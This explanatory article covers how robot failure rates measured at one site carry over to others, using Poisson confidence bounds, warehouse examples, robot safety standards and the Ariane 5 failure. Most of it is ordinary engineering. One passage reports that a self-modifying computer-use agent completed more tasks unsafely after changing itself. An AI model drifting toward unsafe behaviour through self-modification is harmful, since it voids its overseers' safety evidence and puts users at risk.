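# Transferring Measured Robot Failure Rates Across Sites, Tasks and Operating Conditions

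## What a measured failure rate depends on

A robot's failure rate is the number of times it fails per unit of use, such as collisions per thousand hours of driving or missed grasps per hundred picks. Manufacturers and operators measure these rates in trials and on working fleets, then want to use them to forecast how the same robot will behave elsewhere. But a measured rate depends on the site as well as the robot. A mobile robot that rarely hits anything in a wide, well-lit warehouse may hit things often in a cramped one, even with the same hardware and software.

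Software engineers recognized decades ago that two people can run the same program and see very different reliability, because one often enters the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this argument to chatbots, and the argument carries over to robots with little change. Transferring a failure rate means using a figure measured at a source site to forecast failures at a target site, and whether that works depends on what determined the original figure.

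### Events divided by exposure

If a robot has k failures in T hours, the basic estimate of its failure rate is k/T. The denominator is the exposure, which is the quantity events are counted against, such as hours, kilometres, picks, tasks or contacts with people. A glossary from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can occur, and requires a stated unit. If a robot spends half its day parked on a charger, where it cannot run into anyone, an operator who counts those hours as exposure halves the measured collision rate without reducing the risk.

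Failure rates per hour and per attempt are not interchangeable. Two failures per 1,000 picks means one failure every ten hours at a station that makes 50 picks an hour, but one every hour at a station that makes 500.

For events spread over continuous exposure, the usual model is the Poisson process. It treats the chance of an event in any short interval as constant and unaffected by what happened before. If the true rate is λ per hour, the probability of exactly k events in T hours is

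P(k) = e^(−λT) (λT)^k / k!

The model is most useful when no failures have occurred yet. After T hours without a failure, the estimate k/T is zero, which is not a credible estimate of the true rate. It is more useful to calculate how high the true rate λ could be before a record with no failures became implausible. The probability of no failures is e^(−λT). Setting it to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper confidence bound, 2.996/T, or about 3/T. At that confidence level, 3,000 failure-free hours support the claim that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, but no stronger claim. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to 6.3/T. For n independent attempts with no failures, the bound is about 3/n. ASTM (2023), the standards body, publishes a practice for samples with zero events, covering both separate items and stretches of time.

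Low rates therefore take a very long time to demonstrate. A claim of less than one event per million hours needs three million hours without an event. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this the approval trap in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety case behind BMW's first "eyes-off" motorway system. They avoid it by testing components separately. In their simplified example, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if any two of the three detect one. Combining the three records gives a failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same figure by testing the whole car would take roughly 100,000 successful stops. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, but fog could degrade several of them at once. It also depends on the 1,000 encounters being representative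 of the road, so the components' failure rates depend on local conditions as much as the car's does.

Failures in ordinary logs may not be independent either. One badly placed pallet can stop a robot six times in an afternoon, and those six stops carry much less information than six unrelated ones. Zhao warns that dependence can leave 2,000 observations with far less information than 2,000 independent trials, and that an analyst who ignores it will report too narrow an interval.

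### Which events count

Deciding which events to count in the numerator of a failure rate takes as much care as choosing the denominator. A task failure means the robot did not do its job, such as when it misses a grasp. A hazardous event is one that could have hurt somebody, such as when a robot drops a heavy carton beside a worker, even if the carton lands on bare floor. An injury is actual harm. A task failure rate does not by itself show how dangerous a robot is, because frequent errors may be harmless and a robot that almost always finishes its task may still do so in a dangerous way.

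The expected number of hazardous events per unit of exposure is the hazard rate. It connects to injuries through a second factor:

injuries per hour = hazardous events per hour × probability that a hazardous event injures someone

That second factor also varies by site. Two warehouses with the same hazard rate can have different injury rates because one has more people on the floor or moves heavier loads.

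When a log records different kinds of events under one label, it is hard to separate them later. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a driverless car's monitor that can either intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only that an error happened, an assessor has to guess how many errors were of each kind. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A warehouse log that lists ten "safety system errors" has the same weakness, because the entry would be the same for ten needless emergency stops as for ten undetected pedestrians.

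### Contexts and their shares

A site-wide failure rate is an average over different kinds of work. Each kind is a context, meaning a set of measurable conditions such as lighting, floor surface, objects handled, people nearby and the instruction given to the robot. A context can be as narrow as Salako and Muhammad's driving example: an urban road on a dry day, at a signalled intersection, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one particular software version.

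The share of exposure that a site spends in each context is its operational profile. Suppose a robot spends T_c of its T hours in context c, and fails there at rate λ_c. It then has on average λ_c × T_c failures in that context. Adding these up over all contexts and dividing by T gives the central formula:

site rate = Σ (share of exposure in context c) × (failure rate in context c)

In symbols, λ = Σ w_c λ_c, where w_c = T_c/T and the shares sum to one. Software testers use the same sum but count demands instead of hours. They divide the possible inputs into subdomains, as *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes, and assign each a probability of use.

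The share of operation in each context matters as much as the list of contexts. Two sites may fall within the same written operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and claimed to work, but use the robot quite differently. For this reason, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) represents a driverless car's operating conditions as a probability distribution over scenarios instead of a set of permitted ones. In its example, a city's roads stay the same between two seasons, but the frequency of rain, glare and darkness changes.

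How often faults surface in use can affect a failure rate much more than how many faults there are. In an old IBM study that Zhao recounts, Adams examined nine large software products and found that about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. The 5,000-year figure depends on how customers used the products, and a customer who used them in unusual ways might have met one of those faults in a week.

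### Two warehouses

In an invented example, a mobile robot in Warehouse A spends 90% of its hours in open aisles, where it has 0.1 hazardous events per 1,000 hours, and 10% at crossings with pedestrian routes, where it has 2 per 1,000 hours. Warehouse B buys the same model but has a tighter layout, so its robot spends 60% of its hours in aisles and 40% at crossings.

| Case | Aisles (share × rate) | Crossings (share × rate) | Events per 1,000 h |
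|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 | 0.29 |
| Warehouse B, same rates as A | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.4 × 2 | 0.86 |
| Warehouse B, poorly lit crossings | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.4 × 5 | 2.06 |

Applying A's figure of 0.29 to B without adjustment gives a rate that is wrong by a factor of three. This is called a changed profile, because the robot performs as before in each context and only the shares of the contexts differ. B can easily correct the figure by measuring or estimating its own shares and redoing the sum, but only if A kept its records by context rather than just the total.

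The last row has a different cause, a changed rate within a context. B's crossings are badly lit, so the robot detects people later and its failure rate there rises from 2 to 5. Reweighting does not help, because "crossing" now covers two different situations and the rate measured at A applies to only one of them. The forecast of 0.86 is too low by more than half, and no one could detect the error from A's records.

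Collecting more data at A can make this worse. In 10,000 hours, A's engineers would expect about 1,000 hours at crossings and two events there, which puts the 95% upper bound on the crossing rate at 6.3 per 1,000 hours. That bound happens to be high enough to include B's true rate of 5. After 100,000 hours, with 20 events in 10,000 crossing hours, the bound falls to about 2.9. This describes A's crossings more precisely but is far too low for B, because the confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the events at A and not for the lamps at B.

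The line between the two kinds of change depends on what people measure. If A had logged light levels, "dim crossing" would be a separate context, with a share near zero at A and 40% at B. People could then see before deployment that they had no evidence for that context, and they could test the robot in dim light. This is a reason to divide the records into narrow contexts, but each context then has less data and a looser bound. If a robot has run 3,000 hours without an event, its overall bound is one event per 1,000 hours. If those hours are split equally among ten contexts, each has only 300 hours and a bound of ten events per 1,000 hours. One way to ease this trade-off is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each context also uses data from the others, to a degree that depends on how much the contexts differ.

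The forecast also requires B's own shares, which can only be guessed before B opens. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that similar products and market research give a rough profile of how software will be used, but that the exact profile is hard or impossible to know before release. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single guess. If the crossing share at B could lie anywhere between 30% and 50%, the forecast using A's rates runs from 0.67 to 1.05 events per 1,000 hours.

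Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use their two seasons to work out how much evidence from one setting should count in another that looks no worse. The assessor states 80% confidence that the failure probability per scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The method then finds the least favourable result across all prior distributions that fit those beliefs. For the claim that the summer failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, they find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit the result.

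The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 depends on those inputs. The 90% figure is the weak point because it relies on an estimate that adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. That estimate compares only how often adverse scenarios occur, so it would support the claim poorly if those in summer were harder for the car than those in winter.

### Why learned policies are harder than worn parts

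The context sum works fairly well for mechanical wear. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) treats a robot arm as failed once its positioning error crosses a set threshold. The arm switches between tasks of different severity, and harder tasks make it reach the threshold sooner. The method uses past task records to estimate the long-run share of time the arm spends at each severity, then weights the degradation rates by those shares to get an average. An engineer can identify the variable that drives the wear and get its values from the arm's work history.

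A learned policy is a controller that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a designer. Its failures can depend on a reflection on the floor, the colour of a box or the phrasing of a command, and no document lists which of these matter. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) criticises the profile-based methods built for ordinary software because they ignore a network's sensitivity to small input changes and the enormous number of inputs it can receive.

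Zhao illustrates the sensitivity by comparing neural networks with a pocket-calculator program. A programmer can make the calculator treat "17+25" the same way with or without spaces, but neural networks have no such guarantee. He cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the formatting of prompts to LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, and saw accuracy differ by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is the spread between formats, and Zhao notes that it does not measure how often failures occur in real use. Still, a robot that takes spoken or typed instructions and sees through a camera can encounter this kind of variation in both words and images.

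The rate of 2 at warehouse A's crossings was an average over details that nobody recorded, such as clothing, shadows and the angle of approach, and warehouse B will have a different mix of them. With a learned policy, we should therefore suspect by default that the rate within a context has changed. Matching lighting and layout on a checklist is weaker reassurance that the rate still holds than it would be for a gearbox.

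Updates can also make a measured failure rate out of date, because they replace the system that was measured. A new gearbox of the same model wears much like the old one, but a retrained policy may be better in the aisles and worse at the crossings, and its developers may not know until they test it. Evidence from outside robotics suggests that such shifts can be large. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports on SEAgent, a program that operates a computer screen and modifies itself through experience. The share of tasks it completed unsafely on one benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. This is a single case, and the agent has no body, but a failure rate measured before those changes would have been much too low afterwards.

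If an update voids the earlier evidence, T goes back to zero. A fleet that logs 50,000 hours a month can rebuild a zero-failure bound of 0.06 events per 1,000 hours before the next monthly release. A site whose two robots log 1,000 hours a month cannot get its bound below 3 events per 1,000 hours in that time on its own data, which is ten times the rate in Warehouse A. To get a lower bound, it has to use evidence from other sites or earlier versions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold the car's software fixed in their calculation and leave updates to future work.

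## Defining where a warehouse robot may operate

An operator who wants to use failure data from another warehouse needs descriptions of both warehouses in the same terms to judge how similar they are. Safety standards already require manufacturers and installers to write part of these descriptions.

The relevant US standard for industrial mobile robots is ANSI/A3 R15.08. Pratt (2022), then interim chair of the committee behind the standard, sorts these robots into three types in the talk *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. Type A only drives and navigates on its own. Type B adds an attachment, such as a conveyor. Type C, the mobile manipulator, carries a robot arm.

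### Who describes the environment

Before R15.08, a mobile robot with an arm fell under two sets of rules that sometimes conflicted. *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, published by the International Federation of Robotics, gives the example of restarting after a stop. If someone entered the work area of a conventional industrial arm, an operator outside that area had to restart it, but a guided vehicle that stopped for a pedestrian could restart by itself once the path was clear. It was unclear which rule applied to a guided vehicle carrying an arm.

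Adding an arm or other accessory can also affect the base's sensing, driving, steering and stability, according to Automation World's *Mobile Robot Safety Standard Published*. A collision rate measured for the bare base is therefore weak evidence about the same base with an arm, even in the same aisles.

R15.08 divides responsibility among three parties, each of which has to describe or maintain an environment. Under Part 1 (2020), the manufacturer documents an operating environment in which the robot can run with acceptable risk. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes.

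Part 2, from 2023, applies to the integrator, the company that adapts the robots to a particular site and task. It covers the deployed operating environment, which is the building where the robots will work. Before Part 2, integrators had only general requirements for industrial machinery to follow, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Safety Standard for Industrial Mobile Robot Systems and Applications* (2023).

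Part 3 applies to the user. A3, the trade association responsible for the series, published it in April 2026. Users have to manage changes to the robot's application and to its "current operating environment" (A3, 2026), which may no longer match the site the integrator described.

Pratt quotes a 2022 draft of Part 2 that describes the integrator's work in more detail, although the published wording may differ. The integrator can narrow the manufacturer's limits but must document all of them. It divides the site into zones, states what the robots do in each, and explains how people can safely enter. It also defines the payload, which may include the centre of gravity and how the load is secured as well as the maximum mass. According to the draft, mirrors, glass doors and very dark surfaces can disrupt safety sensors, so the integrator has to document restrictions on adding them later. Otherwise,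 a user could change the robot's failure rate by installing a glass door.

The draft also requires tests in the deployed environment, such as checks of stopping distance and sensor function. Test pieces represent people standing, sitting, kneeling or lying down. These tests can reveal a badly placed scanner but provide little evidence about rare failures. If a robot stops for a kneeling dummy in ten out of ten independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is still 26%.

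International standards do not yet have an equivalent series. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the applications and cells built around them. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), classifies the robot as an incomplete machine. This makes sense for an arm, whose hazards depend heavily on the gripper, workpiece and task added to it. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that the American adoption of ISO 10218 adds a part for users because ISO standards do not address user requirements.

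ISO's working draft 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, would cover mobile machines. In its proposal, ISO explains that ISO 10218 does not address the hazards of mobility, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks does not address attached robot arms. The comment period on the draft closed in December 2025, and a second part on integration is to follow. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover hazards from severe conditions beyond the manufacturer's specification, including freezer work.

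### Intended use and the operational design domain

Engineers had ways to set such boundaries for machinery long before autonomous robots existed. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, designers must determine a machine's limits, including how people will use it, the space it needs and how long its parts will last. A machine's intended use is the use described in its instructions. Designers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker riding on a robot meant to carry only boxes.

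These descriptions can be loose. Omron intends its LD mobile robots for "generally level floors, in wheelchair-accessible areas". The wheels can tolerate damp, but the body must stay dry. A buyer who is unsure whether an application qualifies has to ask the company. This guidance is reasonable for someone choosing a robot, but an analyst cannot use "generally level" to sort 3,000 hours of driving into contexts.

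The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses it for the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. These can include weather, location, time of day and traffic. ISO 34503 adds a common structure for describing them. It groups conditions into scenery (such as road layout), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other road users).

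Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the concept to AI systems in general, including mobile robots. A robot's domain might require a work area free of people, hazardous substances and other machines. The three groups used for roads adapt fairly easily to a warehouse, where they become floors and racking, light and dust, and people and forklifts. A mobile manipulator's domain also needs entries for the objects it handles and the instructions it receives, which matter much less for a car.

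For transferring failure rates, the main advantage of an ODD is that its limits can be measurable ranges. A tilt sensor, for example, can show whether a slope exceeds 3%. The older approach has the advantage of including foreseeable misuse, which makes the designer consider what people will do outside the permitted conditions. Injuries outside those conditions still count, so a forecast that assumes everyone follows the rules will be too low.

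### A sample domain

The following domain is for a hypothetical mobile manipulator that picks items from shelves and takes them to packing stations. Its developers have run it for 3,000 hours in a test warehouse without a hazardous event.

| Variable | Permitted range | Sensor or record | Exposure in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Sealed concrete, dry or damp | Wheel-slip estimate, cleaning log | Dry 2,850 h; damp 150 h |
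| Slope | 0–3% | Tilt sensor | Up to 2%: 2,850 h; above 2%: 150 h |
| Light | 50–1,000 lux | Light meter on the robot | 150 lux or more: 2,700 h; below 150: 300 h |
| Load | 0–100 kg | Load cells | Up to 80 kg: 2,700 h; above 80 kg: 300 h |
| Objects | Cartons and tubs, matte or glossy | Barcode scans matched to an item list | Matte 2,700 h; glossy 300 h |
| People | Up to 4 trained staff within 5 m | Camera count, badge readers | 0–2 people: 2,700 h; 3–4 people: 300 h |
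| Other traffic | Forklifts and pallet trucks | Position tags on the vehicles | None within 10 m: 2,400 h; some within 10 m: 600 h |
| Network | Delay up to 200 ms | Message time stamps | Up to 100 ms: 2,850 h; above 100 ms: 150 h |
| Instructions | Preset commands or typed English requests | Stored text of each instruction | Preset 2,700 h; typed 300 h |

The robot's own sensors are not always the right source for these records. MiR's *General safety precautions*, for a robot that carries loads around warehouses, warns that the robot cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets. Its safety laser scanners detect objects only in one horizontal plane, so a scanner log could show a clear path even when a raised fork sticks out across it. The sample domain therefore uses position tags on the forklifts.

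The row for people needs a training record as well as a camera count, because camera footage does not show whether people have been trained. ANSI explains that Part 1 of R15.08 is primarily for workplaces where people have learned to interact safely with the robots. A warehouse that brings in untrained temporary staff every December could therefore fall outside the domain even if it stays within the limit of four people.

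The records also need a common clock. Jeremy Marvel of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in an interview that position reports from an arm and its base can arrive late (Anandan, 2017, *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standards on the Forefront*). If a robot leaves a ramp just before a logged collision, a delay of a few seconds can put the collision in the wrong context. If the whole record contains only one or two events, this error would change the estimated rates a great deal.

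The instructions row is the weakest in the table. Tests on 1% and 3% slopes give some reason to expect similar behaviour at 2%, but typed English has no scale that would support the same inference. The 300 hours might include 4,000 different requests or the same 40 repeated, and a learned policy could respond differently to a wording that nobody tried. Developers should therefore count distinct requests as well as hours, and should also count picks when the failure is a missed grasp.

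### Permitted, tested and encountered conditions

A warehouse robot's permitted conditions are those the manufacturer, integrator and user allow. Its tested conditions are those in which someone has run the robot and recorded its exposure. Its encountered conditions are those it meets in use at the target site. These sets can overlap a lot or very little, and an approved domain specifies only the permitted conditions.

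In the context sum from the previous section, λ = Σ w_c λ_c, the shares w_c come from the conditions the robot encounters at the target site, and the failure rates λ_c come from the conditions people have tested. We can only use the permitted set to identify which shares should be zero if everyone follows the rules.

If a worker types a request in Spanish to the sample robot, the request is outside the robot's permitted domain, and a language check could catch it. Driving down a damp 3% ramp is within the domain and breaks no rule, but the developers may have almost no data for damp ramps. A monitor that checks only the permitted ranges would not detect this lack of data.

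Developers can also test the robot beyond its permitted conditions. Testing it on a 5% slope, for example, would give some evidence of a safety margin at the permitted 3%. A long record of earlier use also helps, but only where the earlier conditions overlap with the new ones, a limitation that the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket overlooked.

### Why the corners have so little evidence

The sample domain looks fairly well tested when each row is read separately. Every variable has at least 150 hours in its less common range. But the table does not show how often those ranges occurred together. If the variables were independent, the robot would have spent 5% of 5% of its time on floors that were both damp and steeper than 2%, which is 7.5 hours. The 95% upper bounds for zero events get worse quickly:

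| Conditions | Test hours | Upper bound per 1,000 h |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 1 |
| Damp floor | 150 | 20 |
| Damp floor, slope above 2% | 7.5 | 400 |
| Damp floor, slope above 2%, load above 80 kg | 0.75 | 4,000 |

The last bound is four events an hour, which is too high to be useful. The estimate of 45 minutes also assumes that the conditions occur independently. If the test warehouse's only ramp was indoors and always dry, the robot spent no time on a wet ramp.

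Dividing each of the nine variables into two ranges produces 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It would take 3,000 failure-free hours in each combination to support a claim of less than one event per 1,000 hours there, or about 1.5 million hours in total. With three ranges per variable, there are 19,683 combinations, and the total rises to 59 million hours.

Developers could avoid most of this work if the effects of different conditions simply added up, but often they do not. Intertek (2026), a testing company, notes that a mobile robot's stopping distance depends on its payload, the floor, the control system's reaction time and the drive mechanism. When tyre grip limits braking, the distance a robot needs to stop on a gentle downhill slope, after it starts braking, is approximately

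d = v² / (2g(μ − s))

where v is its speed, g is gravitational acceleration, μ is the friction coefficient and s is the slope. Take a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with μ = 0.5 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a damp one. On the dry floor, a 3% slope increases the braking distance from 23 to about 24 centimetres. On the damp floor, the same slope increases it from 57 to 67 centimetres. Someone who tested the slope only when dry would conclude that it hardly mattered.

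Load does not appear in this formula, but under a heavy enough load the brakes, rather than the tyres, can limit stopping, and the stopping distance then grows with the load. Intertek advises companies to measure stopping performance instead of relying on estimates. A few dozen measured stops on a damp ramp with a full load would reveal much more about this hazard than 45 minutes of ordinary driving. Those stops would reveal little about whether a learned grasping policy drops glossy boxes in dim light, and no comparable formula shows which combination of conditions is worst for grasping.

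Software testers often test fewer combinations by choosing set-ups that cover every pair of settings. With two ranges for each of nine variables, there are 144 pairs, and six well-chosen set-ups include all of them. Faults that two conditions reliably trigger together can therefore be found with few set-ups. But any three variables have eight joint settings, so six set-ups must miss at least two of them, possibly including the combination of damp, steep and heavy. Trying each pair once or twice also gives no useful estimate of a low failure rate.

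A combination of conditions that was rare in testing may be much more common at the target site. Suppose a warehouse has a ramp of nearly 3% beside its loading door, where rain blows in. The robot spends 4% of its hours on the ramp, which is damp half the time, so it spends 2% of its hours in a combination that made up about 0.25% of testing. With an upper bound of 400 events per 1,000 hours in that combination, those hours could contribute eight events per 1,000 hours to the site's overall rate, which is eight times the bound for the entire test record.

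The robot's failure rate on the damp ramp is probably far below the current bound, but the developers have too little evidence to show it. The integrator could close the ramp in wet weather, which would remove that combination from the permitted domain. Otherwise, the developers could test the robot on damp ramps. After 600 hours without a failure, the bound would fall to five events per 1,000 hours, and the ramp's possible contribution would fall to 0.1.

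### Can the list of variables be complete?

The sample domain leaves out temperature. A freezer warehouse could satisfy all nine rows even though cold can weaken batteries and frost can cover cameras. Adding a row for temperature would solve that problem, but humidity, dust or magnetic fields could also matter. For a robot with a learned policy, the list might have to include details as specific as the pattern on a worker's jacket.

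This objection is serious because the safety case depends on the list. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, part of its guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, requires the definition to be correct and stay correct throughout the system's life. Developers must include their assumptions in it, but nobody can check an assumption about a variable they never thought of.

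One reply is that the list does not have to include everything. A missing variable causes an error only if it affects the failure rate and its distribution differs between sites. For a condition that is either present or absent, such as a shiny floor, the error within a context is

error = (share at target − share at source) × (rate when present − rate when absent)

Suppose shiny floors account for 5% of the robot's exposure at the source site and 50% at the target, and that the event rate is 2.2 per 1,000 hours on shiny floors and 0.2 on other floors. A forecast that ignores floor type would be too low by 0.9 events per 1,000 hours. If both sites had the same share of shiny floors, the forecast would be correct even if nobody had listed floor type as a variable. Developers therefore don't need to list every variable, but they still have to work out which missing ones matter.

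Changing the building can be easier than extending the list. The Fraunhofer article argues that a more open environment brings more uncertainty and unexpected situations, so narrowing the operating conditions makes the relevant ones easier to cover. A warehouse owner can ban glass doors, repaint a shiny floor or fence off a walkway. This argument is convincing for warehouses, where one company controls the building and trains the staff, but much less so for homes, where the owner may not want to move a mirror.

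Good records help when a site changes. MiR's *Commissioning* calls for a new risk assessment after any major change during installation, and Part 3 of R15.08 makes the user responsible for managing later changes. Both requirements work only if someone realizes that a change affects the robot. A facilities manager who replaces the lamps may not think of this as changing a safety system, so it helps to name lamps and mirrors in the site's instructions.

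Failure data can also show that the list of variables is incomplete. Suppose two warehouses match on every listed variable and each runs the robot for 1,000 hours, with 2 hazardous events at one and 14 at the other. If the events are independent and the true rates are equal, a split at least this uneven has a probability of about 0.4%. The operator has good reason to suspect an unlisted difference, though the counts do not identify it. This comparison is possible only after failures have happened, and two sites give a poor idea of how much a third might differ.

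## Ariane 5 and evidence from earlier use

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry board that Lions chaired, traces the loss to a number that grew larger on Ariane 5 than it could on Ariane 4.

### From a velocity reading to the loss of the rocket

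The rocket measured its movement with two inertial reference units, each a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. One unit sent data to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles, while the other ran alongside as a backup. Both had identical hardware and software.

Before launch, part of this software aligned the unit by finding north and the vertical while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let the launch team halt the countdown in its last seconds and resume without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its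 results were useless.

On flight 501 it led to the loss of the rocket as follows:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The alignment function used this velocity to calculate a value called the horizontal bias.
2. The software converted that value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the value was too large and the conversion caused an error.
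3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow. Its boosters began to separate, which triggered the self-destruct system.

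The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed these three values were either physically limited or far from the limit. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

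The belief was correct for Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity stayed too low during those 40 seconds to cause the error. Further Ariane 4 flights would have added to the record without testing the software at higher velocities. When investigators ran the software with flight 501's actual trajectory, the same failure occurred, so another launch on that path would almost certainly have failed too. The backup could not help because the programme had designed it for random hardware faults, in which one unit breaks and the other keeps working.

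A ground test could have revealed the problem. The supplier tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody fed it simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but decided against this in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. Lions accepts that the technical arguments for this decision were valid, but warns against treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation for Ariane 5.

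### Rules for crediting past operation

Safety standards let engineers count earlier operation as evidence under certain conditions. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, equipment that meets these conditions is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the requirements as very demanding and lists the minimum evidence a user needs. Omron, summarizing the hardware part of the standard, says the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ at all, the claim also needs analysis and testing.

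Aviation has a similar idea called product service history. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the current standard for aircraft software (RTCA, *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*). It allows an applicant to use service history in place of some of the usual development evidence. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), proposes questions for deciding whether such a history is relevant.

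| | Proven in use, IEC 61508 | Service history, as Mutuel and colleagues assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Firmware revision records; evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration control | Part number and the effect of any change to it |
| Environment | Same as before or sufficiently close | Extra endurance tests may be necessary if the new conditions are more severe |
| Use | Clearly comparable application | Interfaces, installation, operating modes, input ranges and data rates |
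| Failure records | Formal system that separates safe from dangerous failures, with regular reviews | Reports detailed enough to classify each failure |

Mutuel and colleagues acknowledge that most paths through their questions lead the assessor to discard the service history. They also propose an alternative that assesses the system as a whole and sets a minimum period of service.

A comparison of software versions would have favoured relying on the Ariane 4 record, but comparing input ranges could have exposed the problem with horizontal velocity. Requiring the same version can even discourage useful changes. Switching off the alignment function at lift-off would have prevented the failure, but it would have meant changing software with a good flight record. Lions presumes that the engineers kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

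Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, argues that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is too lax in asking only for "sufficiently similar" use of software. He imagines a temperature sensor that has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. It normally operates at about 100°C, and when the temperature occasionally spikes to 500°C, the operators shut down the plant. A new plant reaches these temperatures for a few hours every day and keeps running. Its sensors also have a newer supporting chip that reports more errors in such conditions. When several errors arrive together, they overflow a log and crash the software. These crashes happen about every two weeks, although the safety requirement allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

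The new plant always stays within the sensor's specification. In the old plants, each shutdown restarted the software before the log could overflow, so the fault never appeared in the record. Similarly, if staff restart a warehouse robot every night, a fault that takes 30 hours of continuous running to appear could go undetected.

Ladkin concludes that a statistical claim needs an identical distribution of inputs, perfect detection of failures and enough operating hours. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, he asks for 300,000 failure-free hours at 90% confidence or 460,000 at 95%, but the Poisson formula gives about 95% and 99% confidence for these figures. IEC (2016) later published a technical specification with requirements for reusing existing software in safety functions.

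*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) explains that IEC 61508's guidance on statistical testing also assumes that the tests match the distribution of demands in operation and that an adequate mechanism detects any failure. The claim therefore depends on complete reporting. If a log records each failure independently with probability d, T hours without a logged failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(dT) instead of 3/T. A log that misses half of the failures doubles the bound. But the missed failures may not be random. Ladkin's sensor, for example, crashes because of its own log, which may therefore fail to record the crash.

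Strict rules can also favour suppliers with poor records. In Ladkin's story, a careful supplier finds a fault, fixes it and must start collecting hours again for the new version. A competitor that logs half as much and does not change its software wins the contract.

### How much worse a changed profile can be

Few robot sites could meet Ladkin's requirement that the distributions be identical, and the phrase "sufficiently similar" sets no numerical threshold. If each context has the same failure rate at both sites, the contexts' shares of exposure at the two sites limit how far the target's overall failure rate can exceed the source's.

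Let w_c be the share of context c at the source, v_c its share at the target and λ_c the failure rate in that context. For contexts that occur at the source,

target rate = Σ v_c λ_c = Σ (v_c / w_c) × w_c λ_c

The term w_c λ_c is the part of the source rate that comes from context c. Let R be the largest of the ratios v_c / w_c. Failure rates cannot be negative, so replacing every ratio with R cannot lower the sum:

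target rate ≤ R × source rate

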